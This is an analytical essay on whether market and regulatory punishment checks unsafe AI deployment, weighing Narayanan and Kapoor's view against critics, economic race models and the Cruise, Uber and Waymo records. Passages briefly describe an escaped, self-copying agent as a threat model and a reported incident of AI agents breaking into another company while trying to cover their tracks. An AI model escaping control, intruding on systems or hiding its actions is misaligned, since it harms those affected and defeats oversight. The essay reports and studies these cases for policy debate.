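# "AI as Normal Technology" on Market and Regulatory Punishment as a Check on Unsafe AI Deployment

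## What Narayanan and Kapoor argue about accidents and safety races

"AI as Normal Technology" is an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University in April 2025. They argue against the view of AI as an approaching superintelligence. They also address the worry that if careful companies lose business to careless ones, every company has a reason to cut corners. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that companies that deploy AI unsafely tend to lose out, as long as customers or regulators punish them for the harm they cause.

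Narayanan and Kapoor use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, technologies that changed a great deal but did so over decades and under human control. Their safety argument depends on a distinction between development (building, training and testing a model before customers use it) and deployment (putting a system to use as a product or inside an organisation). In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) wrote that a long causal chain runs from better models to effects on society, and that both benefits and risks arise at the deployment end. People and institutions therefore have many places to intervene, and the speed at which models improve matters less than it seems to. The authors expect deployment to be slowest in high-consequence sectors such as medicine, where errors can kill. One of their examples is a sepsis prediction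 tool made by the hospital software company Epic, which did well in the company's own validation but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. The example is slightly awkward, since hospitals were already using the tool when the fault came out.

### Accidents and the incentive to prevent them

In this debate, an accident is unintended harm from an AI system that nobody is using maliciously. Narayanan and Kapoor say the companies that develop and deploy AI systems are mainly responsible for preventing accidents, as with other technologies. How well the companies prevent them will depend on their incentives and the methods available.

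Narayanan and Kapoor are confident about the methods for controlling AI systems. They list auditing before and during use, real-time monitoring, fail-safes that return a malfunctioning system to a safe state, and the security principle of "least privilege", under which a system gets access only to what its task requires. They discuss incentives only briefly, writing that in many cases market forces will give companies enough reason to take care, and that safety regulation should fill the gaps. They reason that a badly controlled system makes too many errors to be worth buying. They imagine a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it ignored traffic laws or tried to steal, its owners would shut it down and redesign it, and no organisation would trust it with anything more important.

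Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that companies also have an incentive to reduce human oversight. A company could require a person to approve every action its AI takes, but that would give up most of the benefit of automation. They expect such a company either to end up approving actions without real review or to lose to a less safe competitor. They call the wish to remove human bottlenecks an "ever-present temptation", but expect the resulting safety risks to hold it in check.

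### Why safety races start and how they end

In a safety race, firms cut precautions to keep up with rivals, so careful firms lose. Narayanan and Kapoor call this an "arms race". They consider such races extremely common in the history of industry, and their examples include steamboats and meatpacking. They say all of these races happened because companies could leave other people to bear the consequences of poor safety.

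Economists call this kind of cost, which a firm's activity imposes on others, an externality. Internalizing the cost means making the firm bear it through liability (a legal duty to pay for harm one has caused), regulation or lost business. The law professor Gabriel Weil gives an everyday example in a 2024 podcast interview, AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*. Drivers who must pay when they hit people have a reason to skip needless trips, stay off their phones and watch their speed. Weil adds that existing injury law internalizes such costs imperfectly and would need some changes to do so for AI companies.

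The arithmetic is simple enough to work through. The figures here are invented for illustration. Suppose that a precaution costs a firm $10 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of a $5 billion accident from 2% to 1%. Expected harm falls from $100 million a year to $50 million, so the precaution saves $50 million for $10 million and is plainly worth having. Whether the firm buys it is another matter. A firm that bears only 10% of the harm saves $5 million by spending $10 million, and skips it. In general a firm that simply weighs expected costs will take a precaution when

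share of harm borne × reduction in probability × size of harm > cost of the precaution.

With these numbers the share must exceed 20%.

Competition makes the problem worse. If two rivals each bear 10% of the harm and only one buys the precaution, that firm is $5 million a year worse off than the other. It can raise its prices, accept lower profits or drop the precaution, and a firm under pressure will be inclined to drop it. If both firms bear all the harm, the one that skips the precaution is instead $40 million a year worse off in expectation. In this sense, Narayanan and Kapoor say that the race "goes away" once regulation forces companies to internalize the costs of their safety practices.

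A firm that bears only part of the harm may still take a cheap and effective precaution. If the same reduction in risk in this example cost $40 million, it would still be worth having for society, but the firm would buy it only if it bore more than 80% of the harm. Firms that pay for half of the damage they do will therefore leave out some of the expensive precautions that society would want them to take.

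Narayanan and Kapoor say that market failures in safety are common without regulation, because consumers find it hard to judge how safe a product is and workers find it hard to judge how safe a workplace is. In a 2025 conversation with Tim O'Reilly, written up by the technology publisher O'Reilly, Narayanan said that safety is amenable to "well-understood market and regulatory interventions" and needs no extraordinary step such as a pause in AI development or a ban on open-source models. In *What Everyone's Getting Wrong About AI with Arvind Narayanan*, a podcast interview by Capitalisn't, private profit with external costs is described as very common in modern AI, with the spread of chatbots among students as one example.

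### Three kinds of regulation

Narayanan and Kapoor name three kinds of regulation that can end a safety race, and each changes the calculation above in a different way. The first governs processes through standards, audits and inspections. A regulator can require the $10 million precaution, and the firm's share of the harm then matters less as long as inspectors can check that the firm complies. The second is liability, which governs outcomes. It leaves the choice of precautions to the firm and makes the firm pay for a larger share of the harm. The third is labelling and certification, which give buyers safety information that the firm has and they lack. Buyers who can see which product is dangerous will avoid it, and the lost sales add to the firm's share.

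Later in the essay, Narayanan and Kapoor are less enthusiastic about some of these tools. They draw on the legal scholars Gary Marchant and Yvonne Stevens, who distinguish risk analysis and precaution, which come before harm, from liability and resilience, which deal with harm once it happens. Narayanan and Kapoor agree with them that the first two suit AI poorly because its risks are so hard to establish before deployment. They consider liability better, though it can be hard to determine what caused a harm, and liability may discourage useful development. They prefer resilience, the capacity of a society to absorb shocks and recover. This preference is slightly at odds with their praise for standards and inspections, which have to be designed before the next accident. Resilience and advance standards fit together best in a field such as aviation, where regulators already know the main hazards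 and, by the authors' account, have held AI to the existing safety standards because they can penalise companies that fall short.

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that safety races in AI may happen, but that they are "sector specific" and each calls for regulation designed for its sector. Their main modern example is self-driving cars, where they think the fortunes of Waymo, Cruise and Uber show commercial success following safety, though Tesla's case is still open.

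### Social media, where the mechanism failed

Narayanan and Kapoor themselves offer a counterexample: social media recommendation algorithms, a kind of AI that critics blame for many social ills. Companies have arguably given safety too little weight in designing them. The companies were also in a race, in which TikTok pressured its competitors to make their feeds rely more on recommendations. Market forces arguably failed to align revenue with public benefit, and regulators were slow to act.

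Narayanan and Kapoor offer two reasons why transport went differently. The first is how easily people can trace harm to its source. When a vehicle fails, investigators can usually connect the injury to the product, and the maker's reputation suffers at once. Harm from social media is extremely hard to trace, and researchers still dispute the connection. In the terms of the worked example, a platform whose harms nobody can trace bears a share close to zero. It loses few customers or lawsuits over them, and a rival gains nothing by taking more care.

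The second reason is that societies have had more than a century to develop standards and expectations for transport safety. In the early decades of the car, they did not regard safety as the manufacturer's responsibility at all. This qualifies the first reason more than Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge, because traceable harm makes punishment possible but people still have to arrange for it. Crashes were easy enough to see in 1920, yet carmakers escaped most of the cost because no settled rule or expectation put it on them.

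Narayanan and Kapoor say that some future uses of AI will resemble transport and others will resemble social media. They do not estimate the proportions, which matter a good deal. They advise gathering evidence early, requiring transparency in new AI-driven sectors and developing norms before harmful practices become established. One case in their 2025 guide looks closer to social media than to cars. AI companions and chatbots that flatter their users had harmful effects that, they noted, surprised most observers.

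Regulators could also act too late if companies and the public adopted a new use of AI very quickly. Narayanan and Kapoor had seen no rapid adoption in consequential tasks when they wrote the paper, even where no regulation stood in the way, and they recommend continuing to monitor the rate of adoption.

### Competition between countries

Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that governments will race, each going easy on its own AI companies for fear of falling behind. They argue that a company with a poor safety culture may be able to leave others to bear the harm it causes, but a country that fails to regulate the use of AI will suffer most of the resulting accidents at home.

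They support this with an analogy to nuclear power, which they think fits accidents with otherwise harmless applications better than nuclear weapons, the usual comparison. There was a nuclear weapons race but no equivalent race in nuclear power. Because the effects of poor safety were local, nuclear power met a backlash in many countries, which most observers think severely held the technology back. The analogy is persuasive for a hospital system or a robotaxi, which can hurt only the people near it, but weaker for software that acts over the internet, where an accident can start in one country and do damage in another.

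Narayanan and Kapoor concede that leaders in a great-power conflict might accept accidents at home so that their AI industry could win abroad. In April 2025 they saw no sign of this. They observed that talk of a race between the United States and China was about building models, and that neither country was rushing to deploy AI carelessly; US state legislators had introduced about 700 AI-related bills in 2024 alone and passed dozens of them. When an interviewer on Capitalisn't asked whether rivalry with China might override the traditional checks on deployment, Narayanan agreed that this was something to worry about.

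### What the authors leave out, and where they might be wrong

Narayanan and Kapoor limit which kinds of unsafe AI their argument covers. They exclude military AI because it involves classified capabilities and has its own dynamics. They also treat misuse separately, including cyberattacks on other countries. In a May 2026 post in the newsletter *AI as Normal Technology*, which shares the essay's title, they explained that an attacker can do harm without first going through the slow process of organisational adoption. Their argument about misuse depends instead on whether a given capability helps attackers or defenders more, and on how much societies invest in defence.

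Narayanan and Kapoor also say little in the essay about races to develop better AI methods, because they locate the risk in deployment. They later conceded, in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026), that they had paid too little attention to risks during development and evaluation.

Narayanan and Kapoor name three ways their optimism about accidents could fail. One is that the competitive benefits of AI might be so great that the usual patterns break down and safety races persist. They reply by citing past races in industry and the regulation that ended them.

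A company might also be so large that it could "take down civilization with it" when it goes bankrupt. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a single AI agent that controls almost every consumer device and misbehaves, destroying data on a catastrophic scale. Punishing the company afterwards would help no one. They accept that this could happen, but they consider such concentration of power a bigger problem than the accident, and they propose decentralisation and resilience in response.

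In the remaining case, an agent from an obscure company escapes, copies itself and causes a catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor class this as misalignment, meaning that an AI system acts against the intent of its developer or user, and they consider catastrophic misalignment the most speculative of the risks they discuss. They do not rely on escape being difficult. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a conversation published in the same month as the essay, Ajeya Cotra, then an adviser at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, raised escape and self-reproduction as dangerous capabilities to watch for. Narayanan answered that people should assume every model is capable of both, and build defences that do not depend on containing it.

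With this label, the argument about incentives no longer covers the escaped agent. A small company may have every reason to be careful and still be unable to pay for a catastrophe, or to survive one and learn from it. For this case, Narayanan and Kapoor look to the defences they also propose against misuse, such as better cybersecurity and hardened infrastructure, which have to work whether or not anyone punishes the company that let the agent out.

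## Replies from writers on AI risk

Most of the writers who replied to the essay argued about how far and how fast AI will advance, and gave less attention to the claim that markets and regulators punish unsafe companies. Two of their objections directly concern that claim: the gains from winning may exceed any penalty, and a company cannot pay damages greater than its own worth. Two others, about fast adopters and about AI use inside laboratories and governments, are relevant to it only because they concern how often anyone is in a position to punish a company.

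### Aggressive adopters set the pace

The AI Futures Project wrote the longest reply, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025). The group is also behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems automate AI research and soon surpass humans. It accuses Narayanan and Kapoor of looking only at the most cautious adopters, such as hospitals buying sepsis software, and argues that the most aggressive adopters will determine how fast AI spreads.

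Its main example is Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI built into the social network X. In July 2025, after an untested update, Grok called itself "MechaHitler" and posted abuse for hours. The company took it down briefly, and once it was back, millions of people went on asking it factual questions. A Turkish court blocked some of its posts. In the same month, the US Defense Department signed contracts worth $800 million with four AI companies, including xAI. The reaction was stronger in January 2026, after people used Grok to make sexualised images of real people without their consent. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked the chatbot, and regulators in Britain and the European Union opened formal investigations.

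The first episode is awkward for Narayanan and Kapoor. They argue that punishment works in transport mainly because harm can be traced to its source, and everyone could trace the harm here too. But the harm was mostly offence, and regulators moved faster once there were identifiable victims, so the case is weak evidence about what would happen after an AI system injured someone.

The AI Futures Project also argues that doctors and lawyers started using chatbots without waiting for their institutions. It cites a finding that 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and a rise in AI use among legal professionals from 19% to 79% in one year. Both figures are weaker evidence than they seem. The 76% came from a poll of just over 100 physicians. Only physicians who already used general-purpose chatbots could take part, according to the American Hospital Association's *Are AI Chatbots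 Ready to Aid in Clinical Decision-Making?* (2024), so the poll does not measure the share among all doctors.

The lawyers' figure came from the legal software company Clio. LawNext's *AI adoption by legal professionals jumps from 19% to 79%* (2024) presented both numbers as shares of legal professionals, but in Clio's *Highlights from the Legal Trends Report* the 19% is a share of law firms, so the two may not be comparable. Law360's *Most Legal Professionals Say They Have Adopted Some AI* reported that, among the 79%, 34% had adopted AI minimally and 8% universally. A survey by another software vendor, reported in Litify's *47% of Legal Professionals Are Now Using AI* (2024), found much lower use that year.

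By 2026, newer data seemed to support the group's conclusion about doctors better than its original evidence had. An American Medical Association (AMA) survey of nearly 1,700 physicians found that 81% used AI professionally, about twice the share in 2023. The most common use was summarising medical research and standards of care, according to mHealthSpot's *Physician use of AI doubles to 81%*. The AMA's *More than 80% of physicians use AI professionally* also cites an estimate by the company OpenEvidence that 40% of US doctors use its medical AI tool every day.

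Narayanan and Kapoor had already replied that "deployment is not diffusion". Millions of people may have access to a tool but use it rarely, or only for minor tasks. An earlier AMA survey counted doctors who used AI to transcribe dictated notes. Only 12% of doctors in 2024 asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11% the year before. Narayanan and Kapoor consider that use sensible, because even an unreliable system can catch errors. Malpractice liability, professional codes and medical device regulation discourage doctors from handing over their decisions to AI.

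*AI as Normal Technology* said that nobody had yet seen rapid adoption of AI in consequential tasks. That claim is hard to maintain for medicine in 2026, since a summary of the standard of care can affect treatment. But a doctor who relies on a bad summary is still answerable to the patient, so rapid adoption has not removed the penalty. Consumer products have no such professional between the AI and the user, although courts can hold the company responsible. The security researcher Bruce Schneier reports in *AI and Liability* (2026) that a German court held Google liable for its AI search summaries and rejected the defence that users could check the answers themselves.

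### A prize larger than the penalty

*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 post by the blogger oliviahelens that also appeared on LessWrong, disputes the essay's claim that poorly controlled AI makes no business sense. It argues that a company may accept a penalty if the gain from being first is large enough, so a lab has a reason to tolerate errors if that lets it move faster. It adds that concern for safety can even increase the pressure to hurry, because many people at the labs believe that the only way to prevent a catastrophe is to reach superintelligence first with a well-aligned model.

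The economist James Miller, in *Adam Smith Meets AI Doomers*, reaches a similar conclusion from textbook economics. Neighbours can bargain with a noisy bakery, and a city government can deal with dirty air, but pollution that crosses borders requires cooperation between countries. Pollution that does its damage decades later is even harder to control, because politicians gain little by preventing it. Miller thinks the risk of extinction from AI combines all these difficulties with expert disagreement, while the reward for building AI is trillions of dollars. Even if everyone saw the danger and would give up much of their wealth to reduce it, competition could keep them building AI. Rivals would overtake a firm that slowed down, and employers would replace a worker who quit. Miller tentatively suggests letting AI companies collude to slow the race, though this might make them too powerful.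 One reader objected that each company would have a strong incentive to break the agreement.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this kind of race mathematically. Each of *n* teams has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so taking precautions lowers a team's chance of winning. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − *e* to each other team, where *e* measures the "enmity" between teams. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone, so at *e* = 1 a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

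Suppose that no team knows how capable it or anyone else is. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning is worth *se* more to it than letting a rival win. The cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the 1/*n* of cases where the team would have won anyway. These effects balance when

*s* = μ/(*en*),

as long as the result is below 1. With μ = 1 and *e* = 1, two teams choose *s* = 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams it is 80%. If the two teams minded losing only half as much (*e* = 0.5), both would take full precautions.

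The authors were surprised to find that more information can increase the danger. In this example, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67% if the two teams know each other's capabilities. This is in some tension with the transparency that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend, but the information in the model is about how close each team is to winning, while customers and regulators who want to punish carelessness need to know about safety practices.

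Armstrong and colleagues' model has no regulator or customers, but it does include a severe punishment, since a disaster leaves the winner with nothing. The teams cut corners anyway because losing the race is also bad for them, and at *e* = 1 it is as bad as a disaster.

*Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) models something closer to market punishment. Teams that ignore safety develop faster and take a larger share of the market, but there is some chance that customers find out and refuse the product. In a simplified example with invented numbers, an unsafe team that moves twice as fast as its safe rival takes two thirds of the market instead of half. Ignoring safety then raises the team's expected share only if the chance of exposure is below 25%. If there is also a prize for finishing first, the chance of exposure has to be higher than that to deter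 the team.

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the Texas A&M economist Gan (2026) tries to measure how much of the race comes from the prize. The three labs in Gan's model can lose everything in a catastrophe, but each ignores the part of the danger that falls on the others. When they race, they pass through the most dangerous stage of development in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common limit on research, they take 69 months, and the chance falls to about 4%. The contest for the prize accounts for 65% of that gap, averaged over the two orders in which Gan removes the causes, and the labs' disregard for the danger to each other accounts for the rest. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is only 25%, the contest accounts for 44%.

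Several of these inputs come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, and Gan presents the results as illustrations. They still expose a weakness in the claim that a safety race "goes away" once companies bear the costs of poor safety, because in Gan's model, making each lab bear all the danger it creates would slow the race but not end it. Gan also doubts that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which xAI and five other companies signed in September 2026, will slow the race. The accord provides for safety audits but sets no penalties or speed limit.

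Narayanan and Kapoor's best answer is that winning the AI race would bring no lasting prize. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, made much the same point in an earlier essay, *Most Technologies Aren't Races*. He writes that nobody won the electricity or car race in a way that mattered for long, and that a country two years behind in AI would have slightly worse AI. In his view, there would be a race to win only if AI passed a threshold and then improved itself extremely fast. Narayanan and Kapoor do not expect self-improvement to produce superintelligence, because better technical design cannot remove the outside obstacles to building and using powerful systems. They concede that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, in which each system helps to build a better one. Their answer also faces the difficulty that companies will race for a prize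 they believe in, whether or not it exists.

### Damage beyond what a company owns

Liability comes after the harm, and a court cannot take more from a company than the company owns. Lawyers and economists call a firm judgment-proof when it could not pay for all the harm it might cause. Suppose a company worth $500 billion could spend $20 billion on a precaution that lowers the chance of a $10 trillion disaster by one percentage point. The precaution is worth $100 billion to society but at most $5 billion to the company, which can lose only the $500 billion it has. A company that simply weighs expected costs will not buy the precaution, and stricter liability makes no difference. The company would have to bear more than 20% of the harm for the precaution to be worth buying, and it can bear at most 5%.

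Writers on catastrophic risk are usually concerned with worse disasters, which might leave no court to impose a penalty. The AI Futures Project wants to prepare for a world in which "we get exactly one chance to handle the biggest risk of all", and oliviahelens adds that a model that rarely makes errors can still be dangerous if one failure is enough to cause a catastrophe.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares raise a related doubt about deterrence in *Making Sense of the Death Race*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They contrast the 10 to 25% chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe given by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, with the standard in bridge engineering, where engineers generally aim for less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of serious structural failure over fifty years. They attribute the labs' behaviour partly to incentives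 but more to optimism and familiarity with extreme risks. If they are right, the threat of a lawsuit may not deter people who are not deterred by the prospect of their own deaths.

Narayanan and Kapoor cite American steamboats as one example of a safety race that regulation ended, but the case also shows how slow the correction can be. Boilers had been exploding since the 1810s, and the explosions continued even though they could destroy the owner's boat and kill the crew. In 1838 Congress required regular boiler inspections and made an explosion evidence of negligence in court. The law gave inspectors no proper standard to apply, and boats kept exploding. By the late 1840s more than 2,000 people had died. Congress did not require pressure tests, limits on steam pressure, and licences for the pilots and engineers of passenger steamers until 1852. Deaths then fell, although an explosion on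 the *Sultana* killed more than 1,100 people in 1865. Congress could correct its first attempt because the country survived each disaster and had time to learn from it.

Narayanan and Kapoor have two answers. One is regulation that requires the precaution in advance, whatever the company is worth. The other is that smaller failures will come first, which they call the continuity hypothesis. They cite the 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face. The agents' behaviour became public while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and poor at covering their tracks. On this view the steamboats are mildly encouraging, since there were many warnings and Congress eventually acted on them.

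### Use inside laboratories, governments and armed forces

The AI Futures Project expects the most important users of advanced AI to be the AI companies themselves, governments and armed forces. If so, the punishment argument would still hold for hospitals and car makers, but it would cover less of the danger. A company that uses a new model for its own research has no customers to lose over it and no sector regulator like those for aviation or medicine.

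AI companies also know how to use their models and can start immediately. The group quotes Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, on the importance of using AI to speed up AI research. It cites a survey in which 51% of government employees used AI daily or several times a week. It also objects to the essay's exclusion of military AI. Armed forces depend on models from civilian companies, so a government worried about military competition may hesitate to regulate those companies at all.

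Racing also makes punishment harder because it encourages secrecy, according to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026). Outsiders cannot punish a practice they do not know about. National leaders have also become more open about wanting to win. Sinha (2026) reports in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?* that President Trump declared at the United Nations in September 2026 that whoever wins "super intelligence" wins. A speech is not evidence that a government will tolerate accidents at home, but in 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor had asked the safety community to keep up the pressure on policymakers to prevent this.

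Narayanan and Kapoor reply that the outside limits they expect to hold back self-improvement would also apply here, so institutions would still have a chance to intervene when a lab tried to use its system in the world. This reply is less persuasive for an agent that reaches the internet during testing, and it does not cover military AI.

### Where the two sides part

The main disagreement is whether advanced AI could cause an accident from which nobody recovers before smaller accidents force companies and governments to correct their mistakes. Even late and partial punishment can do some good if the smaller accidents come first, but otherwise the history of steamboats and cars is a poor guide to AI.

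In *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Asterisk, November 2025), Narayanan, Kapoor and three *AI 2027* writers agree that AI will be a normal technology until "strong AGI", meaning systems that can do virtually everything the best humans can, but faster and more cheaply. They also agree that things would not be normal if strong AGI arrived within the next decade. The three *AI 2027* writers gave median dates for its arrival of 2030, 2033 and 2035.

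Narayanan and Kapoor expect that developers cannot build strong AGI in a laboratory and will need repeated feedback from real-world use, which would limit the pace of development. Small accidents could also happen in public during that use. *AI 2027* argues that progress could accelerate dramatically inside the companies once AI fully automates AI research, in which case there might be much less warning.

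The *Asterisk* article nevertheless shows a good deal of agreement on policy. Both sides regard alignment as unsolved and want people to treat every AI system as possibly misaligned. They would not give current systems autonomous control over critical systems such as data centres or nuclear weapons. They want developers to disclose their safety measures, independent auditors to examine models during and after training, and whistleblowers to have stronger protection. They also want governments to watch for secret, rapid AI progress, which they consider potentially catastrophic.

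## What the self-driving record shows

Narayanan and Kapoor compare four companies that worked on self-driving cars. They credit Alphabet's Waymo with a strong safety culture and the best safety outcomes. Cruise deployed its cars more aggressively and had worse safety outcomes. Critics have often accused Tesla of treating its customers as beta testers, and Uber's self-driving unit was notorious for its lax safety culture. Waymo now leads the market, while Cruise has closed and Uber has sold its unit. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that market success "has been strongly correlated with safety" and that the link is causal.

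Cruise is the best documented of the four. Its history shows that a regulator can cripple a careless company within weeks, but it is much weaker evidence that customers or investors would have done the same.

### The Cruise crash and what regulators heard

General Motors (GM) bought control of Cruise in 2016. Cruise started driverless rides in San Francisco in 2021 and began charging for them the next year. The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues permits for driverless cars. Before the crash that made Cruise notorious, it had already asked the company to halve its fleet after an incident involving a fire truck with its siren and lights on, InsideEVs reported.

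On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car braked but ran her over before stopping. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the car started moving again to pull over and dragged her underneath it for about 20 feet. The human driver had fled, and the police held that driver "most at fault".

The law firm Quinn Emanuel reviewed Cruise's response in a report that Cruise (2024) made public, drawing on more than 205,000 documents and interviews with 88 current and former staff and contractors. A message about the dragging went out to staff at 3:45 the next morning, and more than 100 employees knew of it before Cruise met federal and state regulators later that day. Senior staff were preoccupied with news stories that wrongly blamed Cruise for the first impact. They planned to show regulators a 45-second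 video that included the dragging and let it "speak for itself". A poor internet connection probably kept the regulators from seeing the video properly, and nobody from Cruise told them about the dragging. When the video played properly for San Francisco officials that afternoon, they noticed that the car had moved again and asked about it. The DMV learned of the dragging from another agency.

Cruise also omitted the dragging from two written reports to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car safety regulator. According to NHTSA's *Consent Order*, Cruise first described the dragging in an updated report a month after the crash, although it had given the agency the full video on the first day.

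Accounts differ on whether Cruise meant to deceive anyone. Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and mistakes of judgement, and found no proof of intent to mislead. But it was working for Cruise and GM, and it did not interview the regulators. The law professor Bryant Walker Smith (2024) also noticed that the report quotes Cruise's internal discussions at length but leaves out GM's. Cruise later accepted responsibility for giving NHTSA a false record with intent to "impede, obstruct, or influence" its investigation, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*.

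### The suspension and the fines

On 24 October 2023 the California DMV suspended Cruise's permits to run cars without a driver. Its *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) gives both the cars' performance and Cruise's misrepresentation of safety information as grounds. In the order, the DMV wrote that the cars might be unable to respond safely to incidents involving pedestrians, and that Cruise's omission of information had hindered its evaluation of their safety. Narayanan and Kapoor say that Cruise's licence was revoked, but a suspension is milder, because Cruise could still test cars with a safety driver and could apply to get its permits back.

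Cruise still faced severe consequences. It stopped its driverless service in every city, recalled 950 vehicles and cut 24% of its workforce. Its founder and chief executive resigned, and the company dismissed nine other executives.

The fines were tiny by comparison. Cruise agreed to pay $1.5 million to NHTSA and a criminal fine of $500,000. It also settled with the California Public Utilities Commission, which had accused it of a cover-up, for $112,500, according to Transport Topics' *Cruise Admits to Falsifying Report Over 2023 Crash*. The three total about $2.1 million, not counting any payment to the injured woman. Cruise's operations used $2.2 billion in cash in 2024, according to GM's annual report. At that rate, Cruise used the equivalent of all three fines in less than nine hours. If fines had been the only penalty, a company in Cruise's position would have had little financial reason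 to be more careful or more candid.

### Why General Motors stopped paying

GM kept funding Cruise for more than a year after the crash. It put in $1.3 billion in 2024, up from $0.5 billion in 2023. Cruise also raised $1.4 billion in 2023 by selling securities. By late 2024, Cruise was running cars with safety drivers in Dallas and Houston and planned to resume testing in California.

On 10 December 2024 GM announced that it would abandon its Cruise robotaxi plans. GM (2024) cited the "considerable time and resources" needed to expand the business and an "increasingly competitive robotaxi market". It did not mention the crash. RetailWire's *General Motors Abandons Cruise Robotaxi Plans* (2024) quotes Mary Barra, GM's chief executive, telling analysts that robotaxis were not GM's core business and would take "quite a bit of capital".

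Cruise's finances make these reasons believable. Cruise had lost more than $10 billion since 2016 and brought in less than $500 million, according to WBHM's *GM to retreat from robotaxis*. It used $1.8 billion in cash in 2022, before the crash. GM expected to save more than $1 billion a year by leaving. Transport Topics' *GM to Wind Down Robotaxi Operations Championed by CEO Barra* reports that some outside investors were interested, but that GM's managers thought the future cost too high. GM's shares rose about 3% after the announcement, presumably because investors welcomed the end of the spending.

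Ford and Volkswagen had made a similar choice two years earlier, when they closed Argo AI, their jointly owned self-driving company. Ford said it did not expect the company to make a profit for years. Argo had not had a scandal like Cruise's, so an expensive robotaxi project could fail without one.

### What brought Cruise down

The crash, the incomplete disclosure, the suspension and the cost of competing all contributed, and they are hard to separate fully. The DMV let Cruise keep operating for three weeks after the crash, but for part of that time it did not know about the dragging, so the delay does not show that it would have tolerated the crash alone. Cruise would probably have faced some restriction even if it had disclosed everything, because full disclosure would have revealed a real defect and the DMV had already asked for half the fleet to come off the road over a lesser incident.

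Concealment made Cruise's recovery harder. The company developed a software update that it said would have kept the car still after the collision, but regaining the trust of regulators who believed it had misled them took longer. Quinn Emanuel called the suspension a "self-inflicted wound".

The suspension then worsened Cruise's commercial position. While it was off the road, Cruise earned almost nothing and kept spending, and Waymo expanded into more cities. Mathews (2024), in *With General Motors pulling the plug on Cruise*, points out that Waymo was by then Cruise's only major competitor. The competition GM complained about was therefore partly a result of the suspension. But GM had been losing large sums on Cruise for years before the crash, so the suspension probably brought forward a retreat that GM might have made anyway.

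Narayanan and Kapoor write that regulation played a "small but helpful role", but also that the loss of its licence was a big part of the reason Cruise fell behind. These claims seem to conflict, though they can both be true if "small" refers to how few rules California imposed. In that case, Cruise is an example of what a licensing authority can do. It is little evidence about the market, because passengers had barely three weeks to abandon Cruise before the DMV took away its licence.

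### Uber

In March 2018 an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Arizona's governor suspended Uber's testing in the state, and federal investigators later criticised the company's safety culture. Mathews writes that Uber never regained trust and sold its self-driving unit two years later as it tried to become profitable.

Investors continued to back the unit after the death. In April 2019 Toyota, its supplier Denso and SoftBank agreed to invest $1 billion in it at a valuation of $7.25 billion. By the time Uber sold it to the start-up Aurora in December 2020, the pandemic had badly hurt Uber's main business. The deal valued the unit at about $4 billion and included a $400 million investment by Uber in Aurora. Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that safety was "a factor" in Uber's failure is fair, but the need to save money explains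 the timing of the sale better than the crash does.

### Waymo

Waymo has the strongest published safety record of the four. Waymo (2026) compares its cars with human drivers in the same areas over the same period, and counts crashes regardless of who was at fault. Its latest figures cover more than 270 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. Waymo reports 82% fewer crashes causing injury than human drivers would have had over that distance, and 95% fewer causing serious injury or death.

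The figure for injury crashes is solid because it rests on many crashes. Waymo estimates that its cars were in 841 fewer than human drivers would have been, which implies about 185 crashes instead of about 1,025. Serious crashes are much rarer. In the data to March 2026, Waymo reports 47 fewer of them, a 94% reduction, which implies about three instead of 50. That gap is large enough to be convincing, but one or two more crashes could noticeably change the percentage.

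There is even less evidence about deaths. American drivers are involved in a little over one death per 100 million miles, so at that rate 270 million miles would produce only three or four. Schneier's *AI vs. Human Drivers* quotes a 2016 paper's calculation that showing a car is reliable could take hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions. According to Quartz (2026), analysts also note that Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads the company has already mapped. This makes it harder to predict how the cars would do elsewhere. It matters less for the comparison within Waymo's cities, because the human benchmark comes from the same areas.

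These numbers show how Waymo compares with human drivers, but Narayanan and Kapoor's argument depends on how it compares with its rivals. Waymo also drove most of those miles after Cruise's collapse. In late 2023, Waymo's published comparison with human drivers covered only about 7 million miles. Cruise had driven more than 5 million, and the October crash was its first to injure a pedestrian. Nobody could have reliably ranked the two companies by serious injuries at that point, although Cruise's other incidents had already worried the DMV.

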